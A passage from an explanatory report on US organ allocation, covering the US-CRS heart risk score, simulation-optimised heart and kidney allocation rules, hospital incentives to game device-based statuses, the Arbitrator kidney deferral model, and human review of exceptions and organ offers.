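The leading proposal to replace the six statuses is the US Candidate Risk Score (US-CRS), a classical statistical score whose first version appeared in 2024. In Newswise's *Updating allocation algorithms could help donor hearts reach the transplant patients*, senior author Parker says the team expected machine learning to predict much better, but a fairly standard regression turned out to be accurate. *Development and validation of a risk score predicting death without transplant* (Zhang, Narang and Jasseron, 2024) describes the current statuses as open to manipulation, which was one reason to build a score based mostly on blood tests.

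The OPTN's heart committee was interested but had doubts. Lyden, White and Parker tried to address them with a second version in *Exploring a New Framework for US Heart Allocation*. One concern was that an LVAD changes a patient's blood results, so the same result may mean a different risk in a patient with the device. Another was that the sickest candidates tend to get hearts quickly, so the data don't show whether they would have died without a transplant.

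Their draft dealt with the second problem by weighting the patients who were still waiting. Suppose eight of ten equally ill patients receive hearts in the first week. The remaining two then count as five each, to represent all ten in later weeks. This works only if the records contain all the factors that doctors and the allocation rule used to select the other eight. The draft also counted patients' removal from the list because their illness worsened as a bad outcome, alongside death.

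Grace Lyden, Parker and others published the final score in *JAMA* on 12 October 2026. UA.News' *US develops more accurate index for allocating donor hearts* lists its inputs, which include five blood results: albumin, bilirubin, sodium, estimated kidney function (eGFR) and BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. The score also accounts for four categories of device: balloon pumps, durable LVADs, microaxial pumps (small ones that doctors thread into the heart), and ECMO or temporary surgical pumps.

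The researchers tested the score on 8,256 candidates who were not in the training data, comparing people who were waiting on the same date. This is a sensible test because those candidates compete for hearts. A score could do well at separating patients who were never on the list together and still be poor at choosing between two who were. In this test, the score had a mean AUC of 0.807, against 0.693 for the six statuses. HealthDay (2026) reports that calibration within each status was acceptable.

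The team then replayed the match runs for 45,530 donor hearts. Two-thirds of the people who had received a heart moved down the ranking. Among candidates in first place, the share who, without a transplant, died or became too ill for one within six weeks rose from 11.2% to 15.7%. The researchers stopped following candidates at transplant, so these figures don't measure outcomes after surgery.

The rise is good evidence that the score identifies urgent patients better than the old rule. Both rankings drew on the same candidates for the same hearts, and the researchers used patients' actual outcomes instead of the score's own predictions. If the score had reordered patients without identifying urgency better, its top-ranked patients would not have fared worse than the old rule's.

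A rise of 4.5 percentage points across 45,530 hearts does not mean that about 2,000 more lives would be saved. One very ill person, like Alma, may come first on many match runs, and the hospital may decline the heart. The patient who loses first place stays on the list and may die there instead. The study also did not assess survival after transplant, which may fall when sicker patients get more of the hearts. UPMC reports that survival after surgery dropped following the 2018 change, while new strokes and dialysis became more common. In a statement quoted by HealthDay, Parker said the replay strongly suggests the new policy could save more lives. That is a reasonable hope, but only a simulation that follows patients over time could estimate how many.

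The replay also tested a ranking without geographical limits, and 23.0% of the candidates it placed first died or became too ill. Removing the limits raised this share more than changing the score had. But it would also mean longer journeys for many hearts, which raises the risk that they fail, and the 23.0% does not account for this risk. According to UA.News, the researchers want full modelling before anyone adopts the score, including a check that patients with blood type O or LVADs would have fair access to hearts.

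### Choosing a rule by simulation

Researchers can also use a simulator to search for a better rule. *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation* (Anagnostides, Sollie and colleagues, 2025) presents a research simulator built from American records. Decision trees predict whether a hospital will accept an offer, with an AUC of 0.895. Two classical survival models predict how long the patient would live without a transplant (concordance 0.726) and how long a given heart would work in that patient (0.600, not far above guessing).

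The objective is to maximise

total years gained = sum over donor hearts of (predicted years the heart works in the chosen patient − predicted years that patient would live without it).

This is the subtraction in the UK liver score without the five-year limit, so it has the same drawback as the lifetime comparison of Margaret and Tom: urgency can count for little beside a long life after surgery. The simplest rule, which the researchers call myopic, gives each heart to the patient with the largest difference at that moment. They compared it with the current rule and two modified versions. These are the totals for January to March 2019, found by adding the monthly averages:

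| Rule | Predicted years gained |
|---|---|
| Six statuses, as now | 3,052 |
| Six statuses, but no transplants with a negative predicted gain | 3,820 |
| The same, with ties broken by predicted gain | 4,347 |
| Largest predicted gain now | 4,599 |

The myopic rule gained about 50% more years than the current one. But more than four-fifths of that improvement could be achieved while keeping the statuses, by refusing transplants that the model predicted would shorten life and breaking ties by benefit.

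There are two reasons to distrust the size of these gains. First, the researchers stopped following patients at transplant when they trained the waiting-list model, and they do not describe a correction like the one in Lyden and colleagues' draft. If the model therefore overestimates how long the sickest patients would live without a heart, some of the transplants with a "negative gain" may have saved lives. Second, the simulator uses the same predictions to choose patients and to measure the result, so choosing the patients with the largest predicted gains will tend to select the largest overestimates and count them as real. Suppose two patients would each gain five years, but the model predicts four for one and seven for the other. The myopic rule picks the second patient, and the simulator records a gain of seven years.

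The myopic rule doesn't account for who will be easy to match later. To account for this, Anagnostides and colleagues adjusted each patient's predicted gain by adding a number, called a potential, that depends on the patient's blood type. In an invented example, a type O heart arrives. A type AB patient would gain 8.0 years from it and a type O patient 7.5, so under the myopic rule it goes to the AB patient. If the next heart is type A, the type O patient cannot use it, and the two patients gain only 8.0 years in total. If the potentials are +0.4 for type O and −0.6 for type AB, the type O patient scores 7.9 and the AB patient 7.4, so the first heart goes to the type O patient. The AB patient can use the second, and if that patient's gain is still 8.0 years, the total is 15.5.

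The researchers found the best potentials by trying different values on the first three months of 2019, then tested them on the other nine. The new rule gained an average of 31 more years a month than the myopic one, an improvement of only about 1.6%, and did 15 years worse in November. The test also assumed that hospitals accept every offer. In a separate simulation of the myopic rule, assuming universal acceptance instead of current acceptance behaviour raised the total by about 23%. Hospitals' responses to offers therefore affect the predicted total far more than switching to the new rule does.

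Allocating hearts in batches had a similarly small effect. The researchers waited until there were five brain-dead donors or 48 hours had passed, then chose the best set of matches. The gain was between 1% and 3% in the three months they tested, and it depends on donors remaining stable during the wait.

None of these rules has an objective for fairness between groups. A year gained counts equally whoever gets it, so a rule can raise the total while patients from one ethnic group, or those with many antibodies, receive fewer hearts. The potentials favour a blood type only when doing so increases the total. Anagnostides and colleagues acknowledge the gap and suggest a max-min objective, which would choose the rule with the best outcome for the worst-off group. Someone would still have to decide which groups to compare and how many total years of life to give up for the worst-off one. The researchers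 say they are offering a tool for exploring such trade-offs and do not recommend a policy.

### When hospitals respond

Anagnostides and the three other researchers who built the heart simulator wrote the 2026 paper on incentives with Itai Zilberstein. They argue that a policy optimised on past data can fail in practice because doctors, hospitals and procurement organisations will adapt to it. Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification, in which people change the features a model uses if they gain more than they lose by doing so.

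An invented case shows how a hospital might respond to the heart statuses. Victor's heart failure is getting worse, and his doctors could reasonably give him either a durable pump or a balloon pump. If he survives the complications of the device, his chance of being alive in five years is 80% with a transplant and 50% without one.

| | Durable pump | Balloon pump |
|---|---|---|
| Status | 4 | 2 |
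| Risk of death from the device | 2% | 5% |
| Chance of a heart within six weeks | 10% | 70% |
| Chance of being alive in five years | 52% | 67% |

If both devices gave the patient the same 10% chance of a heart, the durable pump would be slightly better, at 52% against 50%. The allocation rule makes the riskier device the better choice. His doctors can choose it simply by taking the rule into account, without lying or neglecting their duty to him.

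Suppose there are 50 patients like Victor and 50 sicker ones who need balloon pumps for medical reasons, with 40 hearts available in the six weeks. At first, 35 hearts go to the sicker group and five to Victor's. If every hospital switches to balloon pumps, all 100 patients are in Status 2, and each has a 40% chance of a heart. Victor's chance of surviving five years is about 59%, still better than before. The sicker patients' chance of a heart falls from 70% to 40%, and the extra risk of the balloon pumps causes one or two more deaths. No hospital can help its own patient by switching back, because a lone patient in Status 4 would come behind the other 99.

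A replay using records from before the switch would have missed this. Retraining the model on later records would not fully solve the problem. If the sicker patients have a 20% risk of dying within six weeks and Victor's group has a 4% risk, the retrained model would associate a balloon pump with an average risk of 12%. Unless other inputs told the two groups apart, the patients who needed the pump would lose priority.

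Hospitals also have reasons to decline hearts. The national registry rates hospitals partly on whether transplanted hearts still work after a year, and its adjustment for difficult cases may be incomplete. A hospital that worries about its rating might therefore turn down a risky heart that would have helped its patient. Anagnostides and colleagues report that small programmes accept offers at a rate nearly 50% higher than large ones, which receive many more offers and can wait for another. If a new rule put sicker patients first, some hospitals might become more cautious, and a simulator trained on their past decisions would overestimate the number of transplants.

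The incentives argument is persuasive about the limits of testing, but it also applies to simple published rules, as the balloon-pump figures suggest. Optimisation could make the problem worse because it favours factors that predicted well in the past, even if hospitals can change them. How much worse is unknown, because nobody has run an optimised heart policy. A rule that hospitals exploit to some extent could still save more lives than the current one.

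### Making a rule harder to game

One remedy is to rely on inputs that are hard to manipulate. Doctors can choose a device more easily than they can change a bilirubin level. The first US-CRS counted ECMO and some surgical pumps but not balloon pumps. The 2026 version does count them, perhaps with good reason, since an earlier draft of the second version somewhat underestimated the risk of patients in Status 2, where balloon pumps are most common. Counting a device can therefore be fairer to patients who need it, even though it gives hospitals a reason to use the device more.

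The published figures are not enough to show whether the extra information is worth that risk. The first version's AUC was 0.79, which is 0.11 higher than the 0.68 for the statuses. The new version also leads by 0.11, but the two studies used different data and tests. Before adopting the score, the OPTN could ask for a direct comparison of the score with and without balloon pumps, and for the number of places a typical patient would gain by having one. Few doctors would use a riskier device for a small gain in priority. A continuous score should help, because it has no boundary where one device moves a patient past a whole tier.

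To discourage manipulation, Anagnostides and colleagues propose checking cases at random and penalising a hospital if a board finds that it could not justify a device clinically. If the board checks one case in ten, the penalty must be more than ten times what the hospital gains by gaming the rule. Such audits should deter clear abuse, but they would do little in Victor's case, because his doctors could defend either pump. Heavy penalties might also frighten doctors away from devices that patients need. Some evidence from elsewhere in the system suggests that scrutiny works. Out-of-sequence allocation fell from 20% in 2024 to 9% by early 2026, after federal officials began examining it.

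Designers can also test for gaming by rerunning the simulation with 10%, 30% and 50% of patients like Victor switching to the device that earns more priority, and reject a rule if its advantage disappears. These percentages would be guesses, but so is the usual assumption that nobody switches, which is a poor guess given what happened after 2018.

Staged adoption would replace some of the guesses with data. The OPTN could first calculate the new score for every candidate without using it for allocation. This would expose missing laboratory results and software errors, but not gaming, since nobody gains by raising a score that has no effect. Some regions could then start using the score before others, ideally in random order, while analysts tracked deaths, device use and declined offers. The comparison would be imperfect because hearts and patients cross regional boundaries, but it would separate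 the rule's effect from national trends better than the before-and-after comparisons available for the 2018 change. The OPTN should decide in advance what rise in balloon-pump use would make it pause, because once hospitals have adapted to a rule, dropping it would move some of their patients down the list.

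## Automating clear cases and passing the rest to people

A rule that works well on average can be unreliable for some kinds of cases. Designers can restrict it to cases where the evidence is strong and have it defer on the rest, meaning it makes no recommendation and another decision-maker takes the case. They must then decide how strong the evidence has to be.

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) proposes a machine-learning system of this kind for deceased-donor kidneys, called the Arbitrator. It advises a procurement organisation whether to keep offering a kidney down the match run or to place it out of sequence because it is likely to go unused. It does not rank patients. Kidneys deteriorate while staff work through the list, so leaving the sequence early may save one, but the candidates who are skipped lose their chance to receive it.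 The Arbitrator is still at the research stage, and the team has tested it only on past records.

### What the model predicts

The Arbitrator estimates the chance that a hospital will accept a kidney for one of the first 100 candidates on the match run. Pollack and colleagues chose 100 because hospitals accept few kidneys after that point. Of the kidneys that hospitals eventually accepted, 90% were accepted by position 100. Of all kidneys still unplaced at that point, 58% were discarded, compared with 20% of kidneys at the start of the list. A kidney can reach position 100 after fewer than 100 refusals, because hospitals can set filters that decline some offers automatically.

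The data cover 143,821 kidneys from 2016 to 2019 and from 2023 to mid-2025, excluding the worst of the pandemic. The team learned its rules from 70% of donors, used another 15% to measure how reliable each rule was, and kept the remaining 15% for the final test.

### The threshold

The Arbitrator can make two kinds of mistake. It can keep a hard-to-place kidney in sequence, which risks losing it, or it can take an easily placed kidney out of sequence, which bypasses candidates for nothing. Pollack and colleagues give the first mistake a cost of 1 and the second a cost of β. If p is the chance of early acceptance, the expected costs are

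keeping the kidney in sequence: 1 − p

taking it out of sequence: β × p

Keeping it is at least as good when 1 − p ≤ βp. Adding p to both sides gives 1 ≤ p(1 + β), so the kidney should stay in sequence when

p ≥ 1 / (1 + β).

The researchers set β at 0.5 for their main results, which puts the threshold at 2/3. A kidney with a 60% chance of early acceptance has an expected cost of 0.40 if it stays and 0.30 if it leaves, so it should leave, although a hospital would probably have accepted it. At 70%, the costs are 0.30 and 0.35, so it should stay. If β were 1, the threshold would be 1/2 and fewer kidneys would leave. If β were 0.25, the threshold would be 4/5.

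The choice of β is a moral judgement about how much fairness to give up for a better chance of using a kidney. If β is 0.5, two needless bypasses are as bad as leaving one hard-to-place kidney in sequence. A regulator worried about public trust in the waiting list might want a higher β, while a patient no hospital would otherwise reach might want a lower one. Pollack and colleagues leave methods for eliciting this preference from clinicians and procurement staff to later work.

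A single β also gives different mistakes the same penalty. A needless bypass gets the same penalty whether it skips two people or 90, and whether they have waited six months or six years. The penalty of 1 for leaving a hard-to-place kidney in sequence is also the same whether nobody used the kidney or it found a recipient further down the list, as about a fifth of those in the test set did. The formula assigns no penalty for taking a hard-to-place kidney out of sequence, even if the attempt to place it fails.

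### Three groups of kidneys

Nobody knows the true value of p for a kidney, so the Arbitrator sorts kidneys into groups using readable rules and estimates each group's rate of early acceptance with a 99% confidence interval. A model certifies an action, meaning that the evidence is strong enough to act on, only if the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold.

The three groups below come from the same decision tree. The donor index is the Kidney Donor Profile Index, which runs from 0% (best) to 100% (worst). Kidneys in the first two groups also had little scarring, came from donors who had no coronary angiogram, and were recovered after 2019.

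| Kidneys in the group | 99% interval for early acceptance | Decision at a threshold of 66.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Donor index 41.5–60.5%, creatinine 1.675–2.595 mg/dL | 37.7–64.5% | Leave the sequence |
| Donor index 41.5–60.5%, creatinine up to 1.675 mg/dL | 68.2–76.4% | Stay in sequence |
| Donor index up to 41.5%, creatinine up to 2.595 mg/dL, at least 10% fibrosis (a form of scarring) | 48.6–71.0% | Abstain |

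The intervals use Wilson's formula for a proportion. If hospitals accepted a share s of n kidneys early, the limits are

[s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 2.576 for a 99% interval. The first group had 86 kidneys in the data set aside for measuring reliability. The published limits imply that hospitals accepted 44 of them early, or 51%, and putting those numbers into the formula gives 37.7% and 64.5%. The second group had 788 kidneys, so its interval is much narrower.

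The third group's rate is around 60%, below the threshold, but the tree defers because the sample is too small to rule out a rate above it. If the group had contained 1,200 kidneys with the same rate, the interval would have run from about 56% to 64%, and the tree would have certified leaving the sequence.

The published rules are short enough to read, but they are incomplete. One requires less than 10% fibrosis and also no biopsy, although pathologists measure fibrosis from a biopsy. The rule makes sense only if a blank result passes the test, and the paper's appendix confirms that the printed descriptions omit the conditions for missing values. A clinician checking the rules would need the full versions, because the treatment of a blank field can decide who benefits, as it did in Stanford's vaccine formula.

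### Combining two models

The tree in these examples is one of the Arbitrator's two interpretable models. It was built with CART, a standard method, and sorts each kidney into exactly one group.

The other model, SparseRF, begins with a random forest, a large collection of trees that together predict better than a single tree. A forest has too many rules for anyone to check, so the team used an algorithm to select 80 that preserve much of its behaviour. If a kidney matches several of these rules, the model takes the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit. Two rules with intervals of 70–80% and 55–64% would give 55–80%, and the model would abstain. It also abstains if no rule applies.

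The Arbitrator acts if both models certify the same action, or if one certifies an action and the other abstains. It defers if both abstain or if they certify opposite actions. In the test, the models rarely certified opposite actions. Of the 1,393 deferred kidneys, both models abstained on 1,043 and conflicted on 350.

The deferred kidneys were meant to represent cases a human expert would handle, but the study instead used XGBoost for them, a more accurate model that combines many decision trees and is too complex for a person to check.

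### Results on past kidneys

The test set held 21,574 kidneys, and hospitals had accepted 65.5% of them early. The Arbitrator resolved 93.5% with readable rules and deferred the other 6.5%. "Accuracy" below is the share of kidneys for which the advice matched what had happened, counting early acceptance as a reason to stay in sequence.

| Who certified | Kidneys | Arbitrator's accuracy | XGBoost's accuracy |
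|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 17,121 (79.4%) | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| CART only | 1,689 (7.8%) | 56.5% | 65.8% |
| SparseRF only | 1,371 (6.4%) | 60.6% | 65.3% |
| Neither, or in conflict | 1,393 (6.5%) | deferred | 70.4% |
| All kidneys | 21,574 | 80.2% | 81.5% |

The last row for the Arbitrator includes XGBoost's decisions on the deferred kidneys. By the cost formula, the Arbitrator's average cost was 0.143 per kidney, 9.1% above the 0.131 for XGBoost alone. That increase is modest, given that people can inspect the Arbitrator's rules. Both did better than a calibrated rule based on the donor index alone, which was right 73.9% of the time.

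The clear cases were mostly the very good and very bad kidneys. The two models agreed on about 94% of kidneys with a donor index of 20% or less and 95% of those at 85% or more. Between 70% and 85% they agreed on only 56%, so human reviewers would mainly see kidneys of middling quality.

The Arbitrator flagged 70.1% of discarded kidneys with a donor index below 85% (1,920 of 2,738) for placement out of sequence, and XGBoost flagged 75.9%. Pollack and colleagues treat a score below 85% as a sign that a kidney was probably usable, because patients must consent in writing before they receive offers of kidneys with higher scores.

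The Arbitrator caught so many partly because it flagged many kidneys overall. Its published error rates imply that it would have taken about 8,000 of the 21,574 test kidneys (37%) out of sequence. Hospitals had accepted about 2,400 of those 8,000 within the first 100 places, so roughly 30% of the bypasses would have been needless by the study's definition. Taking so many kidneys out of sequence follows from setting β at 0.5, and would be a large departure from the match run at a time when federal officials are trying to reduce such departures.

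### Certain about the group, unsure about the kidney

CART certified 1,689 kidneys on its own, each with a 99% interval entirely on one side of the threshold, but its advice matched what happened only 56.5% of the time. The 99% is the confidence level of the interval for a group's average rate, not the chance that the advice is right for a particular kidney in the group.

Suppose researchers knew from a million past cases that hospitals accept exactly 60% of a certain kind of kidney early. If the threshold is 2/3, all kidneys of that kind should leave the sequence, because 60% is below it. For every 1,000 of them, leaving produces a total loss of 300, compared with 400 for staying. But hospitals would have accepted 600 of them early, so the advice to leave would be needless in 60% of cases even though it is the better policy. More data would not help, because the rate is already known.

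The costs therefore explain some of the low accuracy, but not all of it. XGBoost was right on 65.8% of the same kidneys, with an average cost of 0.224 compared with 0.287 for CART. The groups must contain different sorts of kidney that a model with finer distinctions can partly separate. A narrow interval does not reveal this mix because it measures only how well the researchers know the average.

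The Arbitrator also did not defer the hardest cases. XGBoost did better on the deferred kidneys than on those that a single model had certified. Pollack and colleagues hypothesize that outcomes for the kidneys certified by a single model may be inherently harder to predict, while outcomes for the deferred ones may only need a more complex model.

They also tried a stricter policy that acts only when both models agree. It resolved 79.4% of kidneys instead of 93.5%, reduced the extra cost relative to XGBoost from 9.1% to 3.1%, and flagged slightly more of the usable discarded kidneys (72.8%). However, it would send reviewers more than three times as many cases. It looks like the better starting point if reviewers do at least as well as XGBoost, which the study could not test.

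### Checking learned rules against the medical literature

Rules learned from past decisions can repeat the mistakes in them. If hospitals have been turning down good kidneys for a bad reason, an accurate model will learn to predict those refusals. An expert could not review 21,574 recommendations but could read the 113 rules behind them. Some would stand out at once, such as a rule that applies to donors under 65 cm tall, which is presumably a stand-in for being a baby.

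Pollack and colleagues tried this review with an agent based on OpenAI's large language model GPT-6. They asked it to find relevant research and classify each rule. The agent chose 18 research papers and two guidance or monitoring documents. It provisionally retained 62 rules, referred 43 to physicians and proposed reversing eight. If people followed all of this advice, 81% of the test kidneys would still be eligible for automatic recommendations. Of the kidneys that only one model had certified, 32% would lose their eligibility, compared with 10% of those that both had certified.

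All eight proposed reversals would keep in sequence kidneys that the learned rules would take out of sequence. Two concern a cut-off for scarring, and six concern high creatinine, which can come from a sudden kidney injury in the donor. The first group in the table of intervals, which is one of the six, differs from the second only in creatinine. The agent cited recent studies in which sudden kidney injuries in donors did not necessarily shorten the life of the transplanted kidney.

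This is weak evidence that a language model can audit rules by itself. The researchers had told the agent to prioritize creatinine when looking for rules to reconsider, so it did not find that issue on its own. They did not specify search terms or standards of evidence in advance. The agent wrote individual reasons for the eight reversals and several of the referrals, then classified the other rules in batches by their general profile. Pollack and colleagues call the audit exploratory and say it still needs clinical validation.

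The reversals also rest on medical studies of how long a kidney lasts after transplant, whereas the Arbitrator predicts whether hospitals will accept it. In one of the eight groups, the published interval implies that hospitals had accepted only nine of 57 kidneys early. If they continue to do so at that rate, keeping such a kidney in sequence has an expected loss of about 0.84, against 0.08 for taking it out. The research may well show that hospitals are wrong to refuse these kidneys, but in that case the first step is to persuade the hospitals, because changing the rule before they change their practice would probably waste more kidneys. The researchers acknowledge that their most extreme reversal depends on clinicians acting on the new evidence.

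### A flag is not a transplant

Pollack and colleagues estimate that, if the results carried over, the Arbitrator could have flagged about 3,700 of the 8,418 kidneys that went unused in 2023. They describe these kidneys as potentially saved, but a flag only recommends leaving the sequence. The Arbitrator does not identify a destination, so someone still has to find a hospital that wants the kidney and a patient who matches it. Some flagged kidneys may have had faults that the data did not record, and others might have gone unused no matter how early staff expedited them.

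The records leave out the cases that would help most to settle this. The team wanted to study ordinary allocation, so it excluded 16,056 kidneys whose donors' match runs showed any out-of-sequence attempt. Staff presumably considered these kidneys among the hardest to place, or at least the most urgent. *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2024, when staff placed one of a donor's kidneys in sequence and tried to expedite the other, they typically made the first attempt to expedite at position 28, long before the Arbitrator's cut-off of 100.

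The team also guessed some of the outcomes, because the offer records do not say whether a hospital accepted the left kidney or the right one. For 23% of donors, hospitals made exactly one early acceptance, and if both kidneys were transplanted, the team counted both as early. Early acceptance fell from 71.8% in 2016–2019 to 57.8% in 2023–2025, because hospitals became more cautious or donors less suitable. The test kidneys come from the same years as the training data, so the study does not show how well rules learned from one period would work in the next.

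Writing a fixed rule by hand has also proved difficult. The OPTN proposed official criteria for hard-to-place kidneys, and in July 2025 HRSA (2025) passed on complaints from members of the network's data committee. One was that the criteria were so broad that they would include kidneys that did not need special treatment. Another was that any kidney would qualify if it had been in cold storage for more than six hours at acceptance, although the current system cannot establish how long a kidney had been cold when staff first offered it out of sequence. According to the concerns recorded by OPTN (2025), this gap would make the proposed policy impossible to audit. The Arbitrator relies on facts about the donor and the kidney, which are easier to check afterwards. But it does not use the results of earlier offers, so its advice would be the same after 80 refusals as at the start.

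Some of its inputs can also be gamed, as happened with balloon pumps. Several rules depend on whether the donor had a biopsy or an angiogram, and people choose whether to order those tests.

### When the case reaches a person

Sending the deferred kidneys to XGBoost shows how the whole system would perform with a second, more complex model, but not how people would handle those kidneys. People may decide differently after a model has deferred a case to them than they would have without the model.

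Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians. Each read descriptions of nine hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and chose treatments for up to three possible causes. The first three cases came without AI. In the other six, one group saw all of a model's predictions, and the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to mislead them.

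On the conditions where the model was likely to mislead, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI, 50% when they saw its predictions, and 55% when it deferred to them. Hiding bad advice seems to have prevented part of the harm. But clinicians who saw the deferral message failed to give 42% of the treatments that patients needed, compared with 31% without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, although everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that it was not. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may also have contributed.

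A procurement coordinator might similarly take a deferral as a warning about the kidney and expedite it. Nobody has tested this. Before using the Arbitrator, an organisation could compare how often staff expedite a kidney after seeing the deferral with how often other staff expedite the same kidney without any message.

Another approach is to use people's past decisions to learn when a person is likely to do better than the model. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) does this for medical scans with a system called CoDoC. For each past scan, CoDoC needs the diagnostic model's confidence score, the clinician's reading and the confirmed diagnosis. If, say, the model had been right on 70% of scans with a score near 0.4 and clinicians had been right on 85% of them, CoDoC would send new scans with that score to a clinician.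 The designers choose a setting, similar to β for kidneys, that determines how CoDoC trades missed disease against false alarms. The Arbitrator, by contrast, defers when its own evidence is weak, whether or not a person would do better.

In simulations on past scans from British breast screening, CoDoC gave 25% fewer false positives than the usual system of two readers, with equivalent cancer detection and 66% less work for clinicians. Google DeepMind (2023), which helped to develop the system, describes the settings as hypothetical. Learned deferral does not always help. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) tested a standard version on 324 chest X-rays with real radiologists' readings and found that it was 92.0% accurate, the same as the AI alone. Accuracy rose to 97.5% when the system could also pass a case to a radiologist together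 with the AI's opinion.

CoDoC's method would be hard to apply to kidney allocation, which has no equivalent of a confirmed diagnosis. A biopsy can show whether the model or the radiologist was right about a scan, but when staff allocate a kidney out of sequence, nobody learns whether a candidate further up the list would have accepted it in time. Procurement organisations could get some of the missing evidence by taking the kidneys on which the models defer and randomly choosing which to expedite early. Bypassing patients at random would need public approval, but it is easier to justify for kidneys where neither model predictions nor expert judgement can establish which course is better.

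## What human reviewers do to an allocation

When a model defers a case, somebody has to handle it well. In American organ allocation, people can already change the result of a ranking rule at four points, mostly without AI advice. A review board can grant an exception when a hospital argues that the standard score understates a patient's need. A transplant team can decline an organ, a procurement organisation can leave the ranked order, and auditors can examine all these decisions afterwards.

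| Decision | Who makes it | Information | Time | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart exception | Regional review board | The hospital's form and written argument | About a week, with the higher status already in force | Appeal, then a national committee |
| Organ offer | The patient's transplant team | Donor's history and test results | Often an hour or less | A refusal code and the hospital's ratings |
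| Leaving the sequence | Procurement organisation | Refusals so far and the organ's condition | Hours, while the organ deteriorates | A bypass code, which a committee may review |
| Audit | OPTN committees and HRSA | Codes and match-run records | No organ is waiting | Published figures and the press |

### Exceptions

Exceptions exist because no formula captures every patient's risk, but their use can spread. *Fair is fair*, an article on liver distribution, describes a steady rise in the median MELD score as hospitals obtained exception points for more patients. It cites a study of nearly 79,000 transplant patients in which the regions with the least scarcity had the largest share of listed patients with exception points. Priority is relative, so when many other patients gain points, a patient without an exception has to become sicker to keep the same place.

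In May 2019 the OPTN set up the National Liver Review Board to judge requests that fit no standard category. The board decides before the patient receives the points, and it follows published guidance that the OPTN regularly updates. *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) reports that decisions became faster and approval rates fell significantly, with no effect on waiting-list mortality.

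By contrast, a hospital that requests an exception to give an adult heart candidate a higher status gets it at once, and a regional board reviews the request later. The form takes a median of three days to reach the board. The first reviewer then has three days to vote, and if they don't, a substitute has four more. The remaining members vote after that. A Status 1 exception lasts seven days, so it can be nearly over before the board decides whether the patient qualified. If the board refuses, the patient keeps the status during an appeal.

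Ahn and colleagues examined requests from October 2018 to May 2025. Hospitals submitted requests for 11,508 of 30,369 adult candidates (38%), and the boards approved 96.9% of the 32,714 requests. At the median hospital, 26% of candidates had a request, but the share ranged from none to all. More than a quarter of the patients with requests received a heart before the board received the form. If the boards had taken three days to decide after receiving it, 43% would have had their transplant before the decision.

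The boards later denied the requests of 174 patients who had already received a heart in this way. Of the 86 who were in Status 2 at the time, 43 would otherwise have been in Status 4 and 24 in Status 6. The researchers had match-run records for 163 of the 174 hearts and found that these could have gone to 11,374 other candidates. Each heart could have gone to only one candidate, so up to 163 people lost one of these hearts to someone whose request the board denied. The OPTN's heart committee receives reports of such cases, but no public data show whether anyone investigated these.

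Heart requests are probably reviewed afterwards because very ill patients could die while a board deliberates. Only 1.1% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant while their forms were in transit. That figure would probably be somewhat higher if patients had to wait for approval, because these patients already had the higher status and many quickly received a heart. The liver board's record suggests that waiting need not do much harm.

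### Are excepted patients as sick as the others?

Fatma and colleagues used the first version of the US-CRS to compare candidates with and without exceptions at 30% of American heart centres. In the top two statuses, 1,293 of 2,143 candidates had exceptions (60%), so the exception had become more common than the rule. The table gives their scores, along with death rates from a separate study, *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?*

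| | Status 1, standard | Status 1, exception | Status 2, standard | Status 2, exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median risk score (maximum 50) | 50 | 45 | 46 | 42 |
| Share with a score below 40 | 1.8% | 33.1% | 19.2% | 41.3% |
| Death rate on the list, as a multiple of Status 6 | 43.5 | 31.5 | 10.2 | 7.8 |

Part of the gap in scores arises because the score counts ECMO, which most standard Status 1 candidates had, compared with only 5% of those with exceptions. But patients with exceptions also had better bilirubin and albumin results, and fewer of them died, although those in Status 1 had worse kidney function.

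The death rates also partly justify the boards' decisions. Status 1 exceptions went mainly to patients who otherwise qualified for Status 2, and patients with these exceptions died at about three times the rate of standard Status 2 candidates. On average, their risk was closer to that of Status 1 candidates than to that of candidates in the status they would otherwise have had. In Statuses 3 and 4, candidates with exceptions generally had higher risk scores than those without. Many requests evidently deserve approval, but boards that approve 97% of them can hardly be separating these patients from the third or more who have fairly low scores.

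### Accepting and declining offers

A transplant team decides whether to accept an organ offer for a patient, who usually never hears of it. Katherine Screws, the Phoenix woman who joined a second hospital's list, had expected an intestine within about six months but waited three years. KSAT's *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine shows the US organ transplant system's complexity* (2026) reports that she learned how much hospitals differ when staff at a procurement organisation showed her data on declined intestines. She received a transplant within weeks at her new hospital, across the country.

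Intestines are rare and difficult to transplant, but the 16-fold variation between kidney centres shows that the problem extends beyond intestines. The kidney specialist Syed Ali Husain told KSAT that concern about regulators' grades has long made hospitals more reluctant to use imperfect organs.

Teams may also decline a kidney for one patient and accept it for another who is lower on the list. *Characterization of Transplant Center Decisions to Allocate Kidneys to Candidates With Lower Waiting List Priority* covers 3,015 kidney recipients. Their hospitals had skipped 48% of them at least once. The skipped recipients were more likely than the others to be obese (45% against 40%) and to have blood type O (46% against 40%). The share with private insurance was almost the same in both groups. These figures leave out everyone who was skipped and never received a kidney, so they may miss the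 patients the practice hurt most.

There can be good reasons to skip a patient. *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions on patient survival* tests the hypothesis that teams skip patients who would do better waiting for another kidney and choose recipients who would do better with a transplant now. But a patient who does not know about the offer cannot say that they would prefer a mediocre kidney today to two more years of dialysis.

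Transplant teams often decline a kidney for several patients at once. This saves time if the kidney is unsuitable for all of them, but it may mean that nobody has weighed the kidney against each patient's prospects.

### Decision aids that learn from refusals

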